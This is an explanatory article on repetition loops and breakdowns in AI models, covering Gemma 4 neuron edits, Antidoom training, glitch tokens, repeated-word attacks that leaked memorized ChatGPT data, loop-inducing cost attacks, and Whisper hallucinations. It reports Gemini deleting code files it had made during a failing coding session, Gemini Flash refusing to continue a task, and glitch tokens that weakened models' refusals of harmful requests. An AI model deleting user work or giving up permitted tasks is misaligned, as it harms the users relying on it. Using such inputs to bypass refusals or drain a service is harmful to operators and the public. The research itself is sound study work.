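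The researchers used these scores only to pick candidates, which they then tested on complete answers. The two steps could favor different layers. In one E2B loop, the first token of "Scorpius" had a probability of 99.997%, and switching off the feed-forward part of layer 13 reduced it to 1.7%. But the edit that worked best was in layer 10, where switching off the chosen neuron changed the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points. The researchers think this neuron has a tiny effect at each token, which adds up over hundreds of tokens. Switching off neurons in a later layer, such as layer 15, only made the model repeat a different constellation.

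The 26B model sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts, so in this model the researchers switched off experts instead of neurons.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 original answers | Loops in 96 new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons switched off | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | Three of 3,840 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
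| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

The researchers chose the edits using the original answers, so those answers overstate the edits' benefit. The new answers, from unused seeds, reworded versions of four prompts, and two new requests to list the U.S. states and the chemical elements, are a fairer test. Across all four models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. But all of these loops occurred on reworded prompts. The two new requests produced none even before the edits, so the experiment provides little evidence about other tasks.

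Reversing a single neuron in E2B was not enough to stop loops reliably. It removed all 13 loops from the original answers, but on the new ones it removed five and created three.

### Random edits and side effects

Random edits to a network can also change how often it loops, so the researchers tested five on each model, matching the chosen edit in layer, type and size. In E4B, the random edits left an average of about 15 loops in the 96 new answers, compared with two for the chosen edit. The chosen edits also left fewer loops than any of the five random ones in E2B with thinking off and in 31B with thinking on. In 26B, however, switching off random experts left an average of 5.6 loops, slightly fewer than the six left by the chosen edit, so there is no good evidence that the three chosen experts had a special role in looping.

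Even in E4B, the neurons do not form a fixed loop circuit. When the researchers repeated the scoring on other looping answers to the same prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10%.

The E2B edit also lowered the model's coverage of items on the new lists from 79.5% to 69.5%. With thinking on, the edited model finished 33 of 48 answers within the token limit, down from 44 before the edit.

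### Endless correction of missing facts

Removing a loop does not help a model recall the sixth episode of *The Wire*. When Lazaridis and colleagues raised the token limit to 4,096 or 8,192, the two small models nearly always finished, but the larger ones often kept correcting themselves until they ran out of tokens. One answer from the 31B model kept returning to the same title for thousands of tokens, with lines such as "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". Each row of the table covers 48 answers to the three prompts that had caused loops, all with thinking on.

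| Model | Tight or soft loop | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits reduced the number of loops, but fewer answers finished. The researchers call the endless correction "doom looping", a term Liquid AI uses for ordinary verbatim loops. They suspect missing knowledge causes the endless correction, but they did not test this directly.

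The 31B edit also disrupted a useful check. Before listing the constellations, the original model often checked the end of the alphabet with the line "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)". With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model produced the full list in five of eight attempts. The edited model succeeded once, and the check was missing from its other seven attempts. The edit targeted repetition, so it may have removed the check because the check is repetitive.

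A mild repetition penalty of 1.15 raised the number of finished answers from 9 to 32 for the edited 26B model and from 10 to 22 for the edited 31B model. The unedited models finished 29 and 18 with the same penalty, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

A stronger penalty damaged other output. The researchers asked E4B 30 times for a long program in Rust. At a penalty of 1.30, 22 answers ran to the token limit, and at least 20 of those contained invalid code. Rust programs often repeat the command `writeln!`. Once the penalty had lowered its score, the model sometimes wrote `writable!`, which does not exist. The same setting changed a standard refusal to "I cannot help with thus". E4B wrote sound code at 1.00 and 1.15, and 31B did so at all three settings. The test used only one prompt, so 1.15 could still cause harm on others.

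### Antidoom compared with editing

Antidoom, Liquid AI's targeted training method, starts by having a model answer prompts that tend to cause loops. A program looks for text that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters and finds the first token of the first repeat. It marks that token as rejected and selects up to 20 other likely tokens as preferred alternatives. In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common rejected tokens were "the" (11.4%), "So" (4.5%) and "Alternatively" (3.2%). Suppressing such ordinary words too strongly would damage the model's reasoning, so the company balances the examples before training.

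Lazaridis and colleagues compared Antidoom with their own approach on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 new prompts and Liquid AI's loop detector. They also measured accuracy on GSM8K.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Answers with a loop | Answers that finished | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 95 | 88.2% |
| 100 neurons reversed | 104 | 166 | 95.2% |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 | 189 | 89.8% |
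| Antidoom, one full pass | 26 | Not reported | 15.4% |

Antidoom was clearly better at removing loops, provided training stopped in time. Liquid AI also warns that overtraining can degrade a model and create new loops. Even with no detected loops, fewer than half the answers finished within about 4,000 tokens. On Gemma's E4B, the method produced only about 2,000 training examples, compared with 20,000 for Qwen. E4B looped in 18 of 96 answers both before and after training, so Antidoom evidently needs many loops to learn from.

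In Liquid AI's own tests, both models scored best with nearly greedy decoding after Antidoom training, although the usual advice is to run reasoning models at a fairly high temperature. The company suggests that high temperatures had seemed helpful mainly because they prevented loops.

### Gemini's self-reproach

Gemini's best-known loops occurred while it was fixing code, and there is no evidence that they share a cause with Gemma 4's collapsing lists. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports from June to early August 2025. In a June screenshot described in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*, Gemini called itself a fool, wrote that it had made so many mistakes that it could no longer be trusted, and then deleted the code files it had created.

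PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* gives the most detailed account. In July, a Reddit user left Gemini running in the code editor Cursor to debug a compiler. After its first attempt, Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic". Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool", and after four more it wrote "I am defeated". It made more than 20 further attempts, with increasingly despairing comments, and said it was going to have "a complete and total mental breakdown".

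The final message moved from a changing pattern to an exact loop. According to a Business Insider report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and its species, then to "this planet", "this universe" and "all possible and impossible universes". It ended by repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Self-reinforcement could explain why Gemini kept repeating the sentence after writing it several times, but not why the text became self-critical.

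On August 7, Google's Logan Kilpatrick called the behavior "an annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that the company was working on a fix. A Google DeepMind spokesperson then told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic, and that Google had already shipped updates to address it and was still working on a fix. Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* quotes the spokesperson's statement. Neither statement gave a cause, and none of the press coverage reports that Google later confirmed a complete fix.

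Users have continued to report loops in newer versions, usually without the insults. *Gemini3 infinite loop*, a December 2025 post on Cursor's forum, shows Gemini 3 repeating "I'll submit. I'll write. I'll confirm. Done." On Google's forum, *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks* describes a model that printed its hidden reasoning and then got stuck on "Done", and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Constantly Repeating itself* reports repetition in Google's coding tool Antigravity. One user in the thread *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3* noticed that loops usually began when the model tried to correct a failed step, as in the compiler case. These posts show that Gemini still loops, but not how often or whether the 2025 bug is responsible.

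### Producing distressed language on purpose

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested whether repeated failure could produce similar language. They gave nine models a range of tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer over three to eight turns. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration expressed in 4,000 responses per model on a scale from 0 to 10.

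More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. At the highest ratings, Gemma's text became incoherent. One response began "IM BREAKING DOWN" and continued with a row of sad faces and a repeating "100 + 100 + 100". The two Gemini 2.5 models stayed coherent, though Flash apologized for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle".

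The study came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, which competes with Google, and used Anthropic's Claude to rate the responses. However, when OpenAI's GPT-5-mini re-rated 260 of them, 78% of its ratings were within one point of Claude's. Shah also repeated part of the experiment in *Gemma Gets Help* and found that Gemma's average frustration score kept rising across 20 rejections.

Frustrated programmers' writing in the training data, which PC Gamer suggested as a possible source of Gemini's self-criticism, explains at most part of Gemma's. Soligo and colleagues compared versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The early versions expressed similar amounts of frustration. When the models continued an answer that began neutrally, the share of highly frustrated continuations rose from 2% to 6% in Gemma after the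 later training, while the finished Qwen and OLMo models produced none. *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (Dhoot, Shah and Africa, 2026) accordingly describes the instability as a failure of character training, which shapes a model's personality. Soligo and colleagues could not identify the step responsible because they had no access to the details of Google's training, and they could not run this comparison on Gemini.

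The researchers reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from Gemma from 35% to 0.3% by training it on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles. Its performance on math and reasoning tests did not drop. The training did not teach the model to recover, though. When the researchers made the retrained model continue an already very distressed passage, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or higher.

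### What the wording shows about inner states

Distressed wording may be an early sign of a change in behavior. In the June case, Gemini deleted its files after the self-criticism. In the experiments, Gemini Flash sometimes refused to continue, writing "I will not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages". But repeated failure could have caused both the wording and the behavior, so these cases do not show that one led to the other.

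The wording is poor evidence that the model feels anything. Gemini has no family to disgrace and is not the "broken man" it called itself in the compiler session, so at least some of the text imitates human writing instead of describing the program. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reports that when users ask Gemini about the problem, it replies that it has no feelings and that this is just a bug. That reply is also a product of training, so it is no better evidence about whether the model has feelings.

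Soligo and colleagues also estimated how strongly Gemma's middle layers represented emotions. They found that their training had reduced this signal too, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text, so the training had changed more than the model's choice of words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model would also need a representation of despair to write dialogue for a despairing character, so finding one does not show that the model feels despair.

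Soligo and colleagues leave open whether Gemma's outputs reflect coherent internal states, role-play or patterns learned from human text. They also warn that training a more capable model to stop producing such language could hide its internal state without changing it.

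## Inputs that make a text model break down

Some inputs can make a working model break down in a single request, whereas Gemini's self-reproach built up over many failed attempts to fix a program. One of the simplest such inputs is a long run of the same word. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that a model supposed to keep repeating a word may stop and write unrelated text.

A model repeating a word can eventually stop repeating it, even though each copy makes another more probable. Yona and colleagues trace this change to the attention sink, the first token of a text, which receives attention that isn't useful elsewhere. After enough copies, the model processes each copy as though it were the start of a text.

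### How a repeated word becomes a false beginning

Yona and colleagues studied the normal mechanism mainly in Llama-2-7B. This model receives no direct signal of a token's absolute position, so its first attention layer has to detect the first token indirectly. The heads in that layer tend to direct each token's attention to other tokens. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives its list of numbers a distinctive pattern. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this pattern by adding very large values to the list, and heads in later layers then give that token most of their attention.

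In a long run of identical tokens, each copy can attend to the others, but they all contain the same information. An average of identical values is that same value, so the result is nearly the same as for a token that attends only to itself. The text before the run still makes a difference, but its share of the attention shrinks as the run grows. If $k$ other tokens come before $n$ copies, and no two attention scores differ by more than $d$, softmax limits the share that goes to the other tokens:

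$$\text{share} \le \frac{k}{k + n e^{-d}}$$

With ten earlier tokens and a $d$ of 3, the share is at most 17% after 1,000 copies and 2% after 10,000. Yona and colleagues prove more generally that, as the run gets longer, the numbers the model computes for the last copy approach those it would compute for the same token on its own.

The neurons that create the sink then also respond to the copies, and the context fills with false sinks. This took about 450 copies in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. The delay could explain why copying can dominate at first and break down later.

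### Testing and repairing the mechanism

To test what these neurons do, the researchers set their activity to zero and gave the models long repetitive inputs. The very large values shrank at both the first token and the copies, so the same neurons are responsible for the real sink and the false ones.

Switching the neurons off entirely would be a poor fix because models depend on the real sink at the first token. The researchers' patch therefore leaves that token alone. It records a neuron's activity at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and applies that value to every later token in the prompt and the answer.

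Without the patch, Llama-1 stopped repeating the given word and began repeating something else, a related word in one example and sentences about the United States in the 19th century in another. In the published example with the patch, the model kept repeating the given word. These examples support the claim that false sinks cause the breakdown, but the researchers do not report how often the patch works. The patch changed scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points, although all five fell slightly in Mistral.

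The explanation also has gaps. Some words never produced false sinks in Llama-2, and the other models' first layers behaved slightly differently. The explanation may not apply to speech, even though the avatar Emma also broke down on a repeated letter.

Rejecting long runs of one token would not remove the weakness. Yona and colleagues found that Llama-2's first layer handles tokens in groups, each with its own attention head, and that different tokens from the same group can create false attention sinks even if none repeats. They did not measure how often such inputs make a model break down.

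### Memorized text from ChatGPT

Researchers discovered in 2023 that repeated tokens made ChatGPT stop following the user's request and output passages memorized from its training data, which can include personal information. In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun warning users that requests for endless repetition might violate OpenAI's content policy or terms of service.

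Nobody has shown how false sinks would release memorized text. Yona and colleagues offer an example in which Pythia-12B, after a short run of one word, produced a passage about 3D printing that paraphrases a web page in its public training data. But 3D printing is a common subject, so the resemblance is weak evidence of memorization. Their experiments cover only older open models and do not establish whether long runs of one token still derail current commercial models.

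### Tokens that training barely touched

A single token can also disrupt a model's output if the model hardly ever saw it during training. Researchers call such tokens glitch tokens. They can arise because developers build the vocabulary separately from the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from characters or bytes and repeatedly joins a frequent pair into a new token. It saves each join as a merge rule and later applies the rules to any text the model receives.

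Developers may build the vocabulary from different text than they use for training. For example, a username that appears thousands of times in a forum's logs could get its own token, then almost disappear if the developers leave those logs out of the training data. Intermediate joins can also produce rare tokens. If a tokenizer forms "breakfast" by joining "br" and "eakfast", the vocabulary then contains "eakfast", but that token almost never appears on its own in training. In both cases, training barely adjusts the numbers that represent the token, so the model learns little about how to use it.

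The most direct way to find such tokens is to test the whole vocabulary. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had ten open models repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. Other methods look for signs inside the model. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li et al. (2024) found that the numerical representations of the 7,895 glitch tokens they studied tend to cluster, so a program can search those clusters for more. *GlitchProber* (2024) presents a method to detect glitch tokens and try to correct the model's internal activity when one appears.

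The table gives the failure rates for six of the models that Tang and colleagues tested. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Failed at least one test | Failed to repeat the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 18.4% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
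| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 19.5% | 9.6% |

These rates probably overstate how many tokens were undertrained. In each model, between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens failed only the character count, which is weak evidence of a breakdown. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, yet the smaller one failed on over 6,000 more tokens, so the tests partly measure how capable a model is. The rates also count vocabulary entries, many of which are probably rare in ordinary text.

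Glitch tokens can still cause practical errors. When asked about an icon library whose name formed a glitch token, one model described a fort-building game instead. It answered correctly when a space in the name split it into ordinary tokens. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and set three tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing an identifier in computer code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. But an answer about the wrong product is a fluent factual error, and the researchers did not measure how often glitch tokens produce word salad or loops.

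### Replacing a glitch token

Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens. This repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also caused 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens to fail, and the overall failure rate rose in both models. Some normal tokens are built from glitch tokens. In the earlier example, a tokenizer that can no longer form "eakfast" cannot form "breakfast" either.

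Their final method keeps the merge rules and edits the tokenizer's output, replacing each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. Many combinations are usually possible, so a program tries the most promising ones in advance and saves the one that works best. The method repaired an average of 85% of glitch tokens and did not change how normal tokens were handled. Accuracy on the three practical tasks rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

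The repair also improved security. When the researchers inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. After the repair, the models gave unsafe answers to 6.1% of the same requests, which suggests that the glitch tokens had weakened their refusals.

### Inputs that look unfinished

There is much less evidence that glitch tokens affect the newest commercial models. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a post about Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but it describes a different problem. The input is ordinary text that seems to introduce something and then stops. Claude sometimes wrote the missing material itself and, when the user asked where it came from, attributed it to the user.

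The post's author first suspected that Claude was showing other people's prompts, but came to think that it was continuing an incomplete one, as a model does before it is trained to be an assistant. Claude's mistaken attribution fits this explanation. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things reports that the behavior spread on X on July 27, 2026, and describes 649 trials with related inputs, one of which produced about 5,000 tokens about a cartographer. In *What Claude saw below*, the first attempt to reproduce the behavior failed because Claude replied that nothing had arrived. The output could be coherent, but it was faulty because it was unrelated to anything the user wanted.

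### An emoji that does not exist

Asking for a seahorse emoji can make a model correct itself repeatedly. In one 2025 exchange, GPT-5 offered a dragon, merpeople, a shrimp and a horse, rejecting each one, then presented a jellyfish as its final answer and rejected that too. Futurism described ChatGPT's response as "stammering".

Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons from the AI researcher Theia Vogel why models behave as if one existed. Many people mistakenly remember a seahorse emoji, so the training data may contain the same mistake. Models may also generalize from the many other sea animals in Unicode. The people's memory may have some basis, because *Long time no sea* (2026) reports that an emoji set from before Unicode adopted emoji included a seahorse.

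Vogel studied the problem with the logit lens, a technique that converts the numbers in a model's middle layers into tokens as if they were the final output. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation of what happens at the last step. The model's final layer produces a list of numbers $h$, and each token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own list $w_i$. The token's logit measures how well the two match:

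$$u_i = h \cdot w_i$$

To write a fish emoji, the model produces numbers that combine "fish" and "emoji" and match that emoji's token or tokens. It does the same with "seahorse" and "emoji", but there is no seahorse emoji to match, so the highest logit goes to a similar emoji, such as a horse or a tropical fish.

The wrong emoji then becomes part of the context, where the model can identify it as a horse and write a correction. The next attempt also fails because the vocabulary still has no token for a seahorse emoji. The missing token explains the wrong emoji better than it explains the repeated attempts, since a model could instead answer that the emoji does not exist, as some do. In a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, one model answered that Unicode has no dedicated seahorse, while another gave a dolphin as the seahorse and listed the deer's code for it.

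The endless corrections in the larger Gemma 4 models look similar to failures with the seahorse emoji, but Lazaridis and colleagues suspected that missing knowledge caused them. In the seahorse case, a model can know what the animal is and still be unable to write the emoji.

### Output that never ends

Every token in an endless answer requires another round of calculation. The server also keeps values computed for earlier tokens in memory, in a key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the answer. A short request can therefore cost the operator far more than it costs the sender, and many such requests could slow the service for everyone else. Length limits and spending caps restrict the damage.

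An attacker can trigger a loop deliberately. *LoopGuard* cites work by Hammouri and colleagues (2025) on prompts that keep a model from stopping, and reports that automated searches can find prompts that reliably cause sustained repetition in controlled tests. Under greedy decoding, a loop can be endless. If a model's context holds only the latest 4,000 tokens and exactly the same 4,000 recur, the model must generate the same tokens that followed them before, none of which was the end-of-sequence token.

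*LoopGuard* also reports loops deliberately induced by requests for strictly formatted data from long, noisy documents and for repeated revision of a long text. Smaller models collapsed earlier and more often than larger ones. Some memory-saving methods made the loops worse because they discard tokens that receive little attention. In a loop, most of the attention goes to the repeated passage, so these methods keep the repetition and discard the varied text that might have helped the model escape the loop.

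These tests, which used greedy decoding and stopped at 2,500 tokens, show that someone can deliberately induce long repetitive output. They don't measure what an attack on a commercial service would cost. For current commercial models, Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about endless repetition in GPT-6. One user's report is evidence that such loops still occur, but it doesn't show that an attacker could cause them at will.

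## Whisper: invented sentences and loops in transcripts

Silence can make a speech recognition model fail in a single request, much as a long run of one word can make a text model fail. OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, often outputs a fluent sentence when a recording contains no speech, and sometimes repeats a phrase dozens of times. It is still widely used. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), users download its large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, compared with 568,000 for Parakeet, an open competitor from Nvidia.

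### Why Whisper writes text in silence

Whisper receives sound as measurements of the strength of each frequency band, taken every 10 milliseconds. The encoder merges neighboring measurements, so a 30-second window becomes 1,500 lists of numbers. The program pads shorter recordings to 30 seconds.

The decoder attends to the tokens written so far (self-attention) and to the encoder's lists (cross-attention). It also writes timestamps, which the program uses to set where the next window starts, so an error in one window can affect the next.

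In Whisper's documentation, OpenAI (2022) suggested that the model hallucinates because it both transcribes the sound and predicts the next word from its general knowledge of language. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transcription*, made word prediction dominate by giving the decoder output from the encoder's later layers instead of its final layer. In one recording, the speaker began "Yes, I need repose", but the decoder, given the output of layer 26 out of 32, wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom."

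Radford and colleagues included some segments without speech in Whisper's training data and trained the model to predict a no-speech token for them. However, OpenAI's program only reads the probability of this token. The decoder still produces a transcript, which the program then keeps or discards.

### The built-in safeguards

Radford and colleagues added several checks to catch bad transcripts. The documentation site Mintlify lists the same thresholds as defaults in OpenAI's transcription program.

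| Check | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio of the text | Above 2.4 | Try again at a higher temperature |
| Average log probability | Below −1 | Try again at a higher temperature |
| No-speech probability | Above 0.6, if the average log probability is also below −1 | Discard the text |

The average log probability of a transcript with $n$ tokens is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

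where $h$ is the encoded sound and $c$ the prompt, as before. An average of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. A sample transcript in OpenAI's *Create transcription*, an ordinary sentence about a beach, has an average of −0.29, or about 75% per token.

The program first decodes at temperature 0. If the transcript fails either of the first two checks, the program tries again at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 until one passes. The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR Model Parameters* quotes Whisper's creators as saying that repeat loops are the most common reason for these retries. They add that transcripts made at the highest temperatures are less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct.

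The rule for silence discards text only when the no-speech probability is high and the text's average log probability is low. If the no-speech probability is 0.9 but the decoder gives each token of "Thank you" a probability of 60%, the average log probability is −0.51 and the program keeps the text. Radford and colleagues combined the two conditions because the no-speech probability was not reliable enough on its own, but the combined rule keeps any invented sentence to which the model assigns a high enough probability.

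Loops also usually have a high probability, so an early version of the program could let them through. When the no-speech probability was high, the program treated a loop as silence and skipped the retries, but then kept the text because its average log probability was too high for silence. OpenAI's *Bugfix* corrected this, and the program now treats a segment as silence only if its average log probability is also low.

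Radford and colleagues measured the benefit on seven sets of long recordings, using the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{missing} + \text{added words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

The full set of measures, which also included beam search and a limit on the first timestamp, lowered the average from 11.0% to 10.0%. Temperature retries made no difference on any of the seven sets once beam search was in use. However, these averages cover mostly normal speech, so they are a poor test of a safeguard against rare failures.

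### How repetition raises the compression ratio

Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* explains that the compression ratio is the length of a text divided by its length after compression with zlib, a standard program for shrinking files. When zlib reaches a passage that has occurred before, it stores how far back to go and how many characters to copy. Further repetitions only increase the number of characters to copy, so they add almost nothing to the compressed size.

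The following example uses the sentence "Thank you for watching." with a space between copies. The compressed sizes follow from zlib's encoding rules.

| Copies | Characters | Compressed size in bytes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 31 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 47 | 35 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 71 | 35 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 95 | 35 | 2.71 |

A single copy of a sentence gets longer when compressed because the format adds some overhead. A single invented sentence therefore passes, as do two or three copies. The fourth copy takes the ratio past 2.4 and triggers a retry. A speaker who really does repeat a sentence four times can trigger a needless retry.

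### How a loop reaches the next window

By default, the program also gives the decoder the transcript of the previous window, which helps it with names and with sentences that cross the boundary. If that transcript contains a loop, the new window starts with several copies of the phrase in its context, and self-reinforcement makes another copy more likely. The program therefore leaves out the previous text when it had to raise the temperature to 0.5 or more. But three copies of "Thank you for watching." would pass at a temperature of 0 and become part of the next window's context.

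In Radford and colleagues' tests, using the previous text lowered the average error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%, but raised it from 4.61% to 6.16% on clips from a late-night comedy show. Cloudflare's *whisper large v3 turbo*, the documentation for a hosted version of Whisper, says turning off this use of previous text may help prevent loops.

### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 sound files without speech, such as animal noises, machinery, static and silence. They removed music because some of it could have contained singing, and they kept the temperature at 0. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the files, and 9.1% of those outputs contained loops.

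"Thank you" made up 24.8% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community", a credit from a volunteer subtitling project, also appeared repeatedly. These phrases suggest that Whisper learned to associate quiet or noisy passages with the closing subtitles of online videos.

Whisper's hallucination rate depended heavily on the length of the audio. The researchers cut or extended 200 of the files to several lengths, and Whisper hallucinated on 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths, so the type of sound alone does not determine what Whisper outputs.

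Noise also affected recordings that Whisper could otherwise transcribe perfectly. The researchers took 80 short recordings of speech and added other sounds before it, after it or both. When the added sounds lasted 30 seconds, they detected loops or common invented phrases in 44.5% of the transcripts.

Beam search, which Radford and colleagues had adopted to reduce loops, did not help here. When Barański and colleagues increased the number of continuations it tracked from one to five, the share of transcripts with a detected hallucination rose from 19.5% to 28.2%. By their figures, loops stayed at about 15% of transcripts, while the common phrases rose from about 5% to 15%. Beam search may produce stock phrases more often because it looks for the most probable text.

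Zolkepli's rates are much higher. Large-v3 wrote words on 26 of 42 silent clips (61.9%) and on 89.9% of 1,168 clips with other non-speech sounds. The settings probably explain much of the difference. Barański and colleagues left OpenAI's default rules on, including the one that discards silent windows, while Zolkepli tested the model with fewer safeguards. Many companies also run Whisper with fewer safeguards. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, offers none of the three thresholds.

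### Invented phrases in interviews

Invented text in the middle of a real conversation can do more damage than a thank-you at the end of a silent recording, which is easy to spot. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often such invented text occurs. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with aphasia and a control group without it. They cut almost 40 hours of English audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023.

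Invented text often changes from one run to the next, so the researchers compared runs to find hallucinations. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the transcripts from two runs both began with a nearly correct sentence, but the first continued "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", while the second described dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers flagged transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than the actual speech, then checked them by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%.

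Whisper produced 312 hallucinated transcripts from these segments, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained false claims to authority, such as invented web addresses. For example, a speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

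Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% in the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, gender, education and other characteristics. They suspected that pauses were the cause, since pauses made up 41% of the recording time for people with aphasia and 15% for the control group. In their statistical model, raising the share of pauses from 15% to 41% while everything else stays the same increases the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, which would explain only part of the gap.

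The overall rate is probably an underestimate, since the method misses any invention that was identical in both runs. However, Whisper soon improved. When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. They found one new case in a random sample of 250 other segments.

Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable hallucinations on the same 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. That conclusion is too strong, because they had selected segments on which Whisper failed, and another service might fail on different ones.

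### Stuttered speech

Stuttering causes even higher rates of hallucination. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) tested Whisper on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. Both researchers stutter. Sridhar transcribed every clip by hand and corrected the stuttering labels on a quarter of them. The two looked for hallucinations by comparing two runs, as Koenecke and colleagues had, and by counting added words.

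| Type of speech | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Stuttered, all types | 14% | 2.9% |
| Prolonged sounds | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Repeated sounds | 22.6% | 6.9% |

The newer version did much better, but repeated sounds were still the hardest to transcribe. In one clip, a speaker repeated a sound while saying "all to", and large-v3 wrote "oh" more than 200 times. The compression check would easily have caught this, so either the safeguards were off or every retry failed. In other transcripts, stuttered words became "oink oink oink" or "blah blah blah", which Sridhar and Wu classify as degrading.

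They ran the two versions through different software, so some of the improvement may not come from the model. The short clips may also have raised all the rates, because Whisper often hallucinated on one-second sounds in the Polish team's experiment. Large-v3 also tends to leave the stutter out of the transcript, which matters to speech therapists and to people who want an exact record of how they speak. For example, it wrote "so just" where large-v2 had written "So, j-j-j-j-j-just".

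### Medical transcription

Doctors use speech recognition to draft notes from conversations with patients, so an invented drug or illness could enter a medical record. OpenAI's original documentation advised against using Whisper for high-risk purposes such as decision-making. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla.

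Nabla told the news agency it had adapted its tool to medical language, knew that Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. It also said clinicians had to review and approve the notes. But the tool deleted the original recordings for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so nobody could later check a doubtful sentence against the audio. OpenAI said it was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations and used researchers' feedback in its updates.

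None of the studies above measured how often Whisper hallucinates during medical appointments. But even if only 1.4% of sentences led to an invention, and each case were independent, the transcript of a 100-sentence conversation would have about a 76% chance of containing at least one. The improvement that Koenecke and colleagues found in late 2023 suggests that the risk is lower with newer versions, if a company uses them with the safeguards on.

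### Where the failures arise in the network

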